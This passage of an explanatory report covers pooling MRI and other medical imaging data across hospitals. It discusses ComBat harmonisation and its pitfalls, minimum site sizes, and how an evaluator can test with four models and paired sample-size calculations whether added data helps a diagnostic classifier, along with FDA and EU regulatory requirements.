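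The percentile bootstrap is a better method. The evaluator draws thousands of random samples from the test patients, allowing repeats, recalculates the score for each sample and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of such methods, found the percentile bootstrap the most robust, although some simple formulas did better with very small samples. No method can give a precise estimate from 20 patients, so evaluators should combine small sites before reporting their accuracy.

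### More sites or more scans per site

The six-site schizophrenia experiment couldn't separate the effect of more sites from that of more people. Svanera, Signoroni and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation*, avoided that problem by keeping the number of scans constant. They trained a network to outline seven types of brain tissue on 1,049 MRI scans from 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 70 datasets. With few datasets, the network did much worse on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. The gap shrank as they added datasets and had disappeared by 70.

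They also kept all 70 datasets and varied the number of scans from each. Performance improved from 1 scan per dataset to 5 and 10, then levelled off between 10 and 15. Training on a larger set of almost 3,000 scans gave worse results, which they attribute to some datasets contributing far more scans than others.

These results suggest that 15 scans per site can be enough for training, but outlining tissue is much easier to learn than a diagnosis. Every scan shows all seven tissues, so one scan supplies a huge number of labelled points, whereas a stroke scan supplies one label. The same software drew the outlines for every dataset, so labelling policy did not vary. A diagnostic classifier would need many more scans in total, but the experiment is good evidence that they should come from many sites.

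### How ComBat adjusts each site

Harmonisation needs larger sites than training does, because each site's correction has to come largely from that site's own scans. The most widely used method is ComBat, which geneticists first used to remove differences between laboratory batches. It works on measurements taken from scans, such as the thickness of the cortex in each region. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* sets out its model, which in words is

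measurement = overall average + effects of age, sex and so on + site shift + site scale × individual variation

ComBat first uses data from all the sites to estimate the overall average and the effects of age and sex, which together give an expected value for each patient. It subtracts that value from the patient's measurement, then calculates the average of the remainders at each site (the shift) and their spread compared with other sites (the scale). It corrects each remainder by subtracting the shift and dividing by the scale, then adds back the expected value. Suppose a patient's expected thickness is 2.5 mm, and the scanner adds 0.1 mm and stretches individual differences by a factor of 1.2. A measured thickness of 2.84 mm becomes 2.5 + (2.84 − 2.5 − 0.1)/1.2 = 2.7 mm.

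A site's estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations with 20 patients and 0.07 with 200. Many psychiatric illnesses change brain measurements by about 0.2 standard deviations or less, so the correction at a small site can be wrong by as much as the disease effect.

ComBat reduces this error by using all of a site's measurements to estimate each shift, a technique called empirical Bayes. If most measurements at a site are about 0.1 standard deviations too high and one seems to be 0.5 too high, part of that 0.5 is probably chance, so ComBat moves the estimate towards 0.1. It moves the estimate further when the site has fewer patients. This works best when a scanner affects most measurements in a similar way, and it can't work with only one measurement per patient.

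### When harmonisation removes the disease

ComBat treats any difference between sites that age, sex and similar factors don't explain as an equipment effect. If one site has more sick patients than another, ComBat can therefore remove disease signal, as with the pathology slides.

Suppose a disease changes a measurement by d. One site has 100 patients and 10 controls, and the other has 10 patients and 100 controls. The disease alone makes the sites' averages differ by (100/110 − 10/110)d, or 0.82d. After ComBat sets the two averages equal, patients and controls still differ by d within each site, but their average difference in the pooled data falls to 0.33d. A classifier that uses one cut-off for everyone therefore loses two-thirds of the signal.

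Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, tested this with real data. To classify dementia and mild cognitive impairment, they used MRI measurements from two sites with these proportions of patients and controls. To predict sex, they took nearly all the women from one study and nearly all the men from another. They also predicted deaths among intensive-care patients with sepsis at 20 hospitals. Ten hospitals contributed almost only patients who died, and the other ten almost only survivors. They then repeated each test with equal proportions at every site. The table gives the AUCs.

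| Task | Linked to site, no harmonisation | Linked, ComBat without labels | Linked, ComBat with test labels | Balanced, no harmonisation | Balanced, ComBat without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or mild impairment | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The figures for linked data without harmonisation are probably too high, because the test patients came from the same unbalanced sites. In the dementia task, a classifier that used only the site would reach an AUC of 0.91. The balanced figure of 0.71 better reflects how much the scans reveal about the disease. ComBat without labels scored below 0.71, so it probably removed some of the disease signal along with the site shortcut. Nieto and colleagues also predicted age from four studies that covered separate age ranges.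 After ComBat, the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone, and its typical error rose from 6.2 years to 15.9.

ComBat can preserve the effect of the diagnoses if it is given them, but this leaks them into the test data. In the thickness example, suppose the expected thickness is 2.5 mm for a healthy person and 2.3 mm for a patient. The measured 2.84 mm becomes 2.70 mm if the label is "healthy" and 2.67 mm if it is "patient". A classifier can combine these small differences over hundreds of measurements to partly infer the label. This version of ComBat also can't process a new patient, because the diagnosis isn't known yet.

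Many researchers also harmonise the whole dataset before they split it into training and test sets. The shifts and scales then depend partly on the test patients, and on their diagnoses if the researchers included those in the harmonisation. To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the shifts and scales from only the training scans in each round of cross-validation and apply them unchanged to the test scans.

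Nieto and colleagues propose PrettYharmonize, a method that aims to keep the disease signal without using the test labels. It harmonises each test scan once as if the person were ill and once as if they were healthy, then trains a second model to combine the two predictions. On the dementia data, where site and diagnosis were linked, its AUC was 0.84, as high as when ComBat was given the test labels. But the link was the same in the test patients as in the training patients, so part of that score may come from it. On simulated data that contained only site effects, where a method should score 50%, PrettYharmonize scored 52% to 59%, much closer to 50% than the 75% to 83% of a classifier without harmonisation.

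On balanced data, neither ComBat nor PrettYharmonize improved on plain pooling in any task. Developers therefore have little reason to use ComBat when sites are balanced, and it can do a lot of harm when disease prevalence differs sharply between them. Real pools rarely differ that sharply, though. Disease shifts a feature's average between two sites by d times the gap in prevalence, where d is the difference in that feature between patients with and without the disease. This shift is 0.33d for the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and NIH but only about 0.06d for MIMIC and NIH, so ComBat would remove very little of the disease signal from the second pair.

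The same problem arises with age. In *Equivariance Allows Handling Multiple Nuisance Variables When Analyzing Pooled Neuroimaging Datasets*, Lokhande, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) show that groups scanned on different manufacturers' machines can cover different age ranges, so matching the groups by age means discarding the scans of everyone outside the shared range. They instead train a network whose internal features change with age in the same way at every site, which lets them keep those scans.

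A more direct solution is to scan the same volunteers, or a standard test object, on every machine. Any difference between the scans then comes from the equipment, so the correction can't remove disease signal. But this is expensive, and researchers have to repeat it as the machines change.

### Minimum site size for harmonisation

Studies disagree about how many people ComBat needs from each site, partly because they measure success differently. *Site effects how-to and when*, an overview of methods like ComBat, considers 20 to 30 people enough and warns that the estimates may be unreliable below 20, especially when researchers also adjust for age, sex and other factors. *Distributed Harmonization* reached a similar conclusion using diffusion MRI, which measures the brain's wiring. In its test of predicting a cognitive score from the scans, ComBat failed to harmonise the data when each site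 contributed at most 10 people.

In a Leiden master's thesis, *The Effect of Training Dataset Size*, van den Heuvel (2023) found almost no minimum number of people per site. He simulated four sites, estimated the harmonisation corrections from 5 to 100 people at each, and checked how well the known link between age and grey matter reappeared after harmonisation. The number of people mattered only when the sites' average ages were far apart and the site effects were small. A correlation across hundreds of people can hold despite errors that would change an individual's diagnosis, so this result doesn't prove that five people per site are enough for a classifier.

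Sites need to contribute considerably more patients when ages differ between sites. *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* varied the total number of people from two sites, how evenly the sites contributed and the gap between their average ages. ComBat estimated the effect of age reliably only with a limited age gap and more than 162 people in total, or about 80 per site if the sites contributed equally.

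A small site can also compare its patients with a large reference population. A normative model predicts the range of a brain measurement among healthy people of a given age and sex, and researchers measure how far each patient deviates from it. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* found that a model needed about 200 healthy people when trained on one dataset alone. A model pretrained on 42,747 people from UK Biobank could be adapted with about 50 local people. The local group had to match the patients in age, and results were worst when it was too young. Hospitals seldom scan 50 healthy people, so this method suits research centres better than emergency departments.

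### Accuracy by site in autism and depression

Site size had no clear effect on accuracy in the ABIDE autism data. Nielsen and colleagues tested 16 sites, each with at least 20 usable participants. The best four sites averaged 65% to 69% accuracy, compared with 60% overall. The correlation between site size and accuracy was only 0.17 (p = 0.53), but with 16 sites the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The classifier also trained on everyone except the person it was testing, so small sites benefited from other sites' data as much as large ones did. An average site had about 60 people, which gives its accuracy a margin of error of 12 points, so even the gap between 60% and 69% could be chance.

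Accuracy was more strongly related to scan length. The classifier tended to do better at sites that recorded more images per person (a correlation of 0.55, p = 0.03). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the correlation was no longer significant when Nielsen and colleagues counted only the images left after removing those spoiled by movement. But the noise in each measured connection strength falls with the square root of scanning time, so doubling a five-minute scan would cut the noise by about 29% without recruiting more people. A site that can recruit only 20 people may therefore contribute more by scanning each of them for longer.

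In the ENIGMA autism data, Zhang-James and colleagues found large differences in AUC between sites. About two-thirds of the variation in the test results was more than chance would explain, as measured by I². The confidence intervals were widest at the smallest sites. They set aside 15% of the participants for testing, only about ten people from an average site, so the AUC of any one site means very little. The learning curve showed that the small sites were still worth including for training.

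*The classification of brain network for major depressive disorder patients* (Zhu, Quan and He, 2023) reports the widest range. It used functional MRI from 1,601 people in China, and accuracy at the 16 sites ranged from 56.9% to 84.2%. Part of that range is due to chance. If the sites had about 100 people each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with the observed 7.2. The rest corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 5.6 points, or ρ of about 0.015. Uneven site sizes would increase the share due to chance, so the true standard deviation and ρ may be lower. At ρ = 0.015, ten sites of 200 patients would be worth about 500 independent patients instead of 183.

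This is a rough estimate from a study with some weaknesses. The sites' average accuracy was 71.4%, almost the same as the 72.1% from ordinary cross-validation. Other large depression studies lost several points at unseen sites. Zhu, Quan and He call their test "leave-one-site-out 10-fold cross-validation", which combines two designs, so some of a site's own patients may have been in the training data. The 72.1% is also the best result from the six settings they tried, and the others gave 63% to 70%.

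None of these studies trained the same classifier with and without its smallest sites, so the cut-off of 20 people in ABIDE is a convention, and there is no direct evidence that excluding small sites improves a classifier. But excluding them does reduce the number of sites, and with it the effective sample size for predicting performance at other sites.

### Grouping small sites into pseudo-domains

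Developers can also group small sites whose scans look alike and treat each group as one site. Perkonigg, Mesenbrink and colleagues did this in *Pseudo-domains in imaging data improve prediction of future disease status* (2021), using data from a drug trial with 74 liver patients at 28 centres, an average of fewer than three per centre. They tried to predict how much fat each patient's liver would contain after 48 weeks from MRI scans taken at the first visit and week 12.

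The researchers first trained one network on the scans of all 53 training patients. They then used a second network, trained on other data, to describe each scan's visual style, such as its texture and contrast, and a clustering program to sort the scans into five groups by style, regardless of centre. They fine-tuned a copy of the first network for each group and used the copies' internal features to make the prediction. The share of variation that the predictions explained (R²) rose from 0.40 with a single network to 0.56 with five.

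The test set had only 21 patients, so the improvement could be chance. An R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63, and with 21 patients the 95% interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.83, which includes the grouped version's 0.75. Fat also changes how a liver looks on MRI, so the groups may reflect how ill the patients were as well as which scanner imaged them.

*Distributed Harmonization* applies the same idea to ComBat by estimating one correction for each cluster of similar sites. With at most 20, 40 or 60 people per site, this did better than ordinary ComBat. With at most 10, it did about as well as no harmonisation. Developers who worry that the clusters will reflect the disease could instead group sites by scanner model and scanning protocol, which hospitals know before anyone looks at the images. They would still need to check that each group contains both patients and controls.

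## How an evaluator can test whether added data helps

An evaluator at the hospital, a regulator or a journal can measure whether another hospital's scans improve a classifier by training it with and without them and testing both versions on the same patients. Shen and colleagues define the gain from an added hospital as the AUC on the home hospital's patients after adding its data minus the AUC before. Direct testing is needed because nobody can yet reliably predict whether one hospital's scans will improve another's classifier. Distance scores between sites explain less than a fifth of the variation in how well classifiers transfer.

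The difference in performance between classifiers trained with and without the added data combines the benefit of more scans with the harm from scans that differ from the original ones. With a few hundred test patients, that difference may be mostly chance. A good test separates the two effects and includes enough patients to detect them.

### The target population and the test set

The evaluator should first write down which patients and scanners the classifier is for. The stroke hospital might write "everyone who has an MRI scan for suspected stroke in our emergency department next year". A company might write "patients with suspected stroke at hospitals that gave us no training data". Added data can help for one of these groups and not the other, as happened in the census experiment.

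The evaluator should next set aside a test set from that population, before anyone trains a model. The stroke hospital could use the 400 most recent of its 2,000 patients. Recent patients are the best available guide to next year's patients, and taking every consecutive patient prevents anyone from leaving out difficult cases. The test set should include blurred scans as often as the department sees them, because removing them would overstate performance. The labels should follow the hospital's rule that only fresh strokes count.

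The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives manufacturers similar advice in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Developers may clean their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. The FDA also advises keeping test data away from the people who develop the model.

Pooling creates extra ways for test patients to leak into training. A patient transferred from a general hospital to a stroke centre may have scans at both, so one scan could be in the added data and the other in the test set. The hospitals can look for such patients by comparing encrypted identity numbers. Using a pretrained network can also cause a leak if the archive it was trained on included the test patients.

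The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. This advice suits the company better than the stroke hospital, which should test on its own patients instead.

### Four models

After 400 patients are set aside, the stroke hospital has 1,600 of its own scans and 10,000 from outside. The evaluator trains four models on these scans.

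| Model | Training scans | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Own data | 1,600 from the hospital | The baseline |
| Full mixture | 1,600 from the hospital and 10,000 from outside | Shows the net effect of adding the data |
| Equal-size mixture | 1,600 drawn at random from all 11,600, so about 220 from the hospital and 1,380 from outside | Shows what the change in composition does when the number of scans stays the same |
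| Cleaned mixture | The full mixture after quality control | Shows whether removing poor scans helps |

All four models should use the same network and pretraining, and the developers should put equal effort into tuning each one. Compton and colleagues kept their comparison simple by using identical settings for every model, but they acknowledge that the pooled models might have done better with a larger network, or if training had stopped when worst-group accuracy was highest. An evaluator who uses settings that suit 1,600 scans may underestimate the benefit of training on 11,600.

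The developers should tune on the hospital's own scans, using cross-validation within the 1,600. They should also choose a separate cut-off for each model, because adding data from a hospital with few strokes tends to lower all the scores.

Each model needs several training runs because its accuracy depends partly on its random starting weights and the random order in which it processes the scans. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, for example, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which could easily hide or reverse a 1-point gain. Averaging five runs of each model reduces this to about 0.6 points. For the equal-size mixture, each run should use a new random draw of 1,600 scans. More runs don't reduce the uncertainty from having few test patients.

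If the hospital can wait, its fifth option is to collect more of its own data. Tan and colleagues included this as a control by training on 2,000 patients from the same intensive-care hospital instead of 1,000 from each of two. The extra local patients generally improved accuracy, but data from the best of the 11 partner hospitals usually improved it more, though probably partly by chance. A stroke hospital that trains on 800 and then on 1,600 of its own scans can roughly estimate how much another year of local patients would help.

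### A worked example

The accuracies in this example are invented. On the hospital's test patients, the model trained on its own data is 78% accurate, the equal-size mixture 75% and the full mixture 79%. The net gain splits into two parts:

full − own = (equal-size − own) + (full − equal-size)

79 − 78 = (75 − 78) + (79 − 75)

1 = −3 + 4

Changing the composition lowers performance by 3 points and having more scans raises it by 4, so the hospital gains 1 point overall. Because these two large effects nearly cancel out, a method that reduces the mismatch could add several points. Without the equal-size model, the evaluator would see only the 1-point gain and might conclude that the outside scans hardly matter. The table shows how an evaluator might interpret other results, all invented.

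| Own data | Equal-size mixture | Full mixture | Composition | Size | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 75% | 79% | −3 | +4 | Try to reduce the mismatch, for example by giving outside scans less weight |
| 78% | 75% | 76% | −3 | +1 | Train on own data and use the outside scans only for pretraining |
| 78% | 80% | 83% | +2 | +3 | Pool, since the variety itself helps |
| 78% | 78% | 78% | 0 | 0 | Stop collecting similar scans and check the labels or the method |

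The split is only approximate. The equal-size mixture contains about 220 of the hospital's own scans and the full mixture contains all 1,600, so some of the 4 points may come from restoring the other 1,380 local scans rather than from the outside ones. The decision should be based on the net gain, which avoids this problem because both models in that comparison use every local scan. The two parts are mainly useful for working out what to try next.

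Suppose quality control removes 1,000 of the outside scans, and a model trained on the remaining mixture is 80% accurate. The one-point gain could come from removing bad scans or from chance. To check, the evaluator can remove 1,000 outside scans at random instead and train again. If that model also reaches 80%, the quality control did not help.

Accuracy keeps the arithmetic simple, but the hospital should also report the AUC, sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy could rise by 1 point because the classifier correctly identifies many more healthy patients while missing a few more strokes, which most stroke doctors would consider a bad trade.

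### How many test patients the comparison needs

Scoring both models on the same patients makes the comparison much more sensitive than testing each on different patients. Only the patients on whom the models disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 10% of patients and the pooled model is 2 points more accurate, it alone is right for 6% of patients and the other model alone is right for 4%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether a split this uneven could easily arise by chance.

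Let ψ be the share of patients on whom the models disagree and δ the true difference in accuracy. The number of test patients needed is

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The results in the table are approximate.

| Patients on whom the models disagree | To detect a 1-point gain | To detect a 2-point gain | To detect a 3-point gain |
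|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 430 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,960 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,740 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Testing the two models on different patients would require far more patients than testing both on the same ones. To detect a rise from 78% to 80%, each model would need its own group of about 6,500 patients.

The stroke hospital's 400 test patients are enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 points if the models disagree on 10% of patients. If the true gain is 1 point, the test has about a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. Of the 40 patients on whom the models disagree, the pooled model would typically be right on about 22 and the other model on about 18, a split that chance could easily produce.

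The hospital can test on more of its scans with five-fold cross-validation. In each round, it trains one model on 1,600 of its own patients and another on the same 1,600 plus the 10,000 outside scans, then tests both on its remaining 400 patients. After five rounds it has paired predictions for all 2,000 patients, enough to detect a gain of about 2 points. The result will look slightly more certain than it is, because the five training sets overlap. Cross-validation also leaves no unused patients for a final check, so it suits a hospital's internal decision better than a submission to a regulator.

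Another option is to run both models on new patients while doctors make their diagnoses without seeing the scores. A hospital that scans 1,000 people with suspected stroke a year would need two years to collect 1,960 patients and nearly eight to collect 7,800, so a single hospital usually can't confirm a 1-point gain.

Sensitivity is even harder to measure for rare findings, because only patients who have the finding count towards it. At the bleed rate Krag and colleagues found in Denmark, a hospital would have to scan about 127,000 people to collect 1,960 bleeds. In practice, evaluators have to combine bleeds from several hospitals, so they learn less about each one.

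A company that wants to sell to new hospitals also has to consider how much the gain varies between sites. Suppose adding a data source raises accuracy by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across hospitals. With three test sites, the minimum the FDA suggests, the average gain would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, however many patients each site contributed. Detecting a 1-point average gain with 80% power would take about 70 hospitals. Three sites may be enough to expose a serious failure, but they can't show a small average benefit.

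### A decision rule written in advance

An evaluator who compares four models on several measures and patient groups will probably find some result that favours pooling. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The evaluator should therefore choose one main comparison, normally the full mixture against the hospital's own data, and write down the rule for acting on it before anyone sees the test results.

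The rule should include the smallest gain that matters, the largest loss that would be acceptable in any important group, and what happens if the result is unclear. The stroke hospital might decide to use the outside scans only if:

- accuracy on its own patients rises by at least 1 point;
- the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss of more than half a point;
- measured sensitivity for stroke does not fall by more than 2 points.

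With 1,960 test patients, the 1-point gain in the example has a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so it meets the first two conditions. With 400 patients, the interval runs from −2.1 to 4.1 points, and the gain fails the second condition. A stricter rule requiring the whole interval to be above zero would reject the outside data in both cases. The hospital could reasonably prefer the stricter rule if using outside data requires contracts, privacy reviews and yearly updates, or the looser one if it already has the data. It has to choose the rule before seeing the result, because anyone who knows the result can find a rule that favours the answer they want.

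With 1,960 patients, the evaluator would have clear evidence of both the 3-point loss and the 4-point gain in the example, since each has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But the evidence of a net gain would still be weak.

### Results by hospital and class, and a probe for the hospital

The evaluator should report results separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital in the test, along with the AUC within each hospital, because a pooled figure can hide a classifier's reliance on which hospital an image came from. Results for small groups should include confidence intervals.

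To check whether a model's internal features identify the hospital, an evaluator can freeze the model, extract its features for each scan, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict which hospital the scan came from. Compton and colleagues used equal numbers of scans from each hospital and tested sick and healthy patients separately, so that the probe couldn't tell hospitals apart by how common the disease was. The features identified the hospital almost perfectly but predicted the disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy.

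A successful probe is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Almost any chest X-ray model has features that reveal the hospital. The evaluator should next look for the pattern of errors that a hospital shortcut would cause, then check the AUC within each hospital, which doesn't change when the cut-off shifts. If pooling lowers that AUC, it has made the model worse at ranking patients.

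The stroke hospital will use the classifier only on its own patients, so it should test for differences within the hospital, such as between two scanners or between the wards and the emergency department. If one of its scanners resembles the machine at an outside stroke centre, the pooled model may give higher scores to every patient imaged on that scanner.

### When the answer differs between hospitals

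If several hospitals run the same comparison, some will probably gain from pooling and others will lose. They should first check whether the difference between hospitals is real. Suppose two hospitals each test 400 patients, and accuracy rises by 3 points at one and falls by 1 at the other. If the models disagree on 10% of patients at both, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could be chance. Until they test more patients, both hospitals should assume their true gains are closer to the 1-point average than their measurements suggest.

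If the difference is real, the easiest remedy is to recalibrate the scores at each hospital. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that converts scores into observed rates of disease. They found that adding data and recalibrating together worked best for improving results in particular patient groups. Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks a hospital's patients badly, because the curve never reverses the order of two patients.

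Local fine-tuning, which helped in Su and colleagues' depression study, can change the ranking. The main risk is over-tuning, so developers need separate local scans to decide when to stop tuning.

Weighting the sites is a compromise between pooling all scans equally and using only local ones, but the form of weighting that worked best in Zhang and colleagues' experiments differed between the two datasets. Each hospital should therefore try several weights, including zero for the outside scans, and choose one by cross-validation on its training patients.

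A separate model is reasonable for a hospital with so many cases that outside scans add almost nothing. But each separate model needs its own test set, updates and monitoring, and a small hospital rarely has enough patients to test one properly. It makes sense for most hospitals to recalibrate first, then try fine-tuning or weighting, and build a separate model only if those fail. They should compare the candidate models on training patients and use the frozen test set only for the final choice.

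### What regulators and reporting standards ask

None of the main rules and standards requires a developer to show that added data improved a classifier. They address whether the data suits the purpose and whether the finished product works.

In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to name the sites that supplied the data, explain any differences between the training and test data, and report results by site and scanner with confidence intervals. It warns that models can learn features specific to a scanner or clinic, for example when all the diseased patients were scanned on the same machine, and that training data from other countries may bias a model if patients or medical practice differ there. But it doesn't ask manufacturers to compare models trained with and without a particular source. A manufacturer could add 10,000 scans, show that its device performs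 acceptably and never find out that it would have performed better without them. This is defensible, because the agency's job is to decide whether a device is safe and effective, not whether it is the best possible version.

The draft dates from January 2025 and is not binding. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It was still a draft when Taylor reported the change on 2 October 2026.

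The FDA's final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), allows a manufacturer to get advance approval for specific updates, such as retraining on scans from new hospitals, so that it doesn't have to make a new submission for each one. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), a plan must describe the changes; the methods for managing data, retraining the model and evaluating the new version; and the likely impact. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change.

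This is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring the test. If the only change is retraining on added scans, comparing the old and new versions is the same as comparing the own-data model with the full mixture. But the manufacturer proposes its own criteria for success, and the guidance does not call for an equal-size model. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators from many countries coordinate their rules, published its own guidance on such plans for software in September 2026.

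Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases and account for the setting where people will use the system. A combination of datasets can meet the requirements even if no single dataset does, so pooling is allowed. A developer could use the four-model comparison as evidence that an outside source is suitable, but the article doesn't require it. Developers also don't have to delete every blurred scan, since a dataset without any would represent emergency patients poorly.

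Article 10 does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to the European Parliament, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. Diagnostic classifiers are normally medical devices that need an outside assessment, so the 2028 date applies to them.

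The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, introduces a data quality and utility label for health datasets that researchers and companies can apply to reuse. The label is compulsory for datasets collected with public funding and voluntary for others. It covers documentation, completeness and accuracy, quality checks, the population included, and any merging with other data. Most of the regulation's rules on reusing health data, including those on the label, apply from March 2029. The label could help a hospital reject an obviously unsuitable source, but it describes only the dataset, and the same well-documented scans might help one hospital and harm another.

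Two voluntary standards from 2024 deal with reporting. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should describe how the development data differs from the evaluation data and, if they examined it, how performance varied between hospitals. Under the STANDING Together recommendations on bias in health datasets, people who compile a dataset should document who is in it and who is missing, and developers should identify in advance the groups a model might serve badly and test it on them. A study could follow both standards without training a model on the original hospital's data alone, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the added scans helped has to ask for that comparison.
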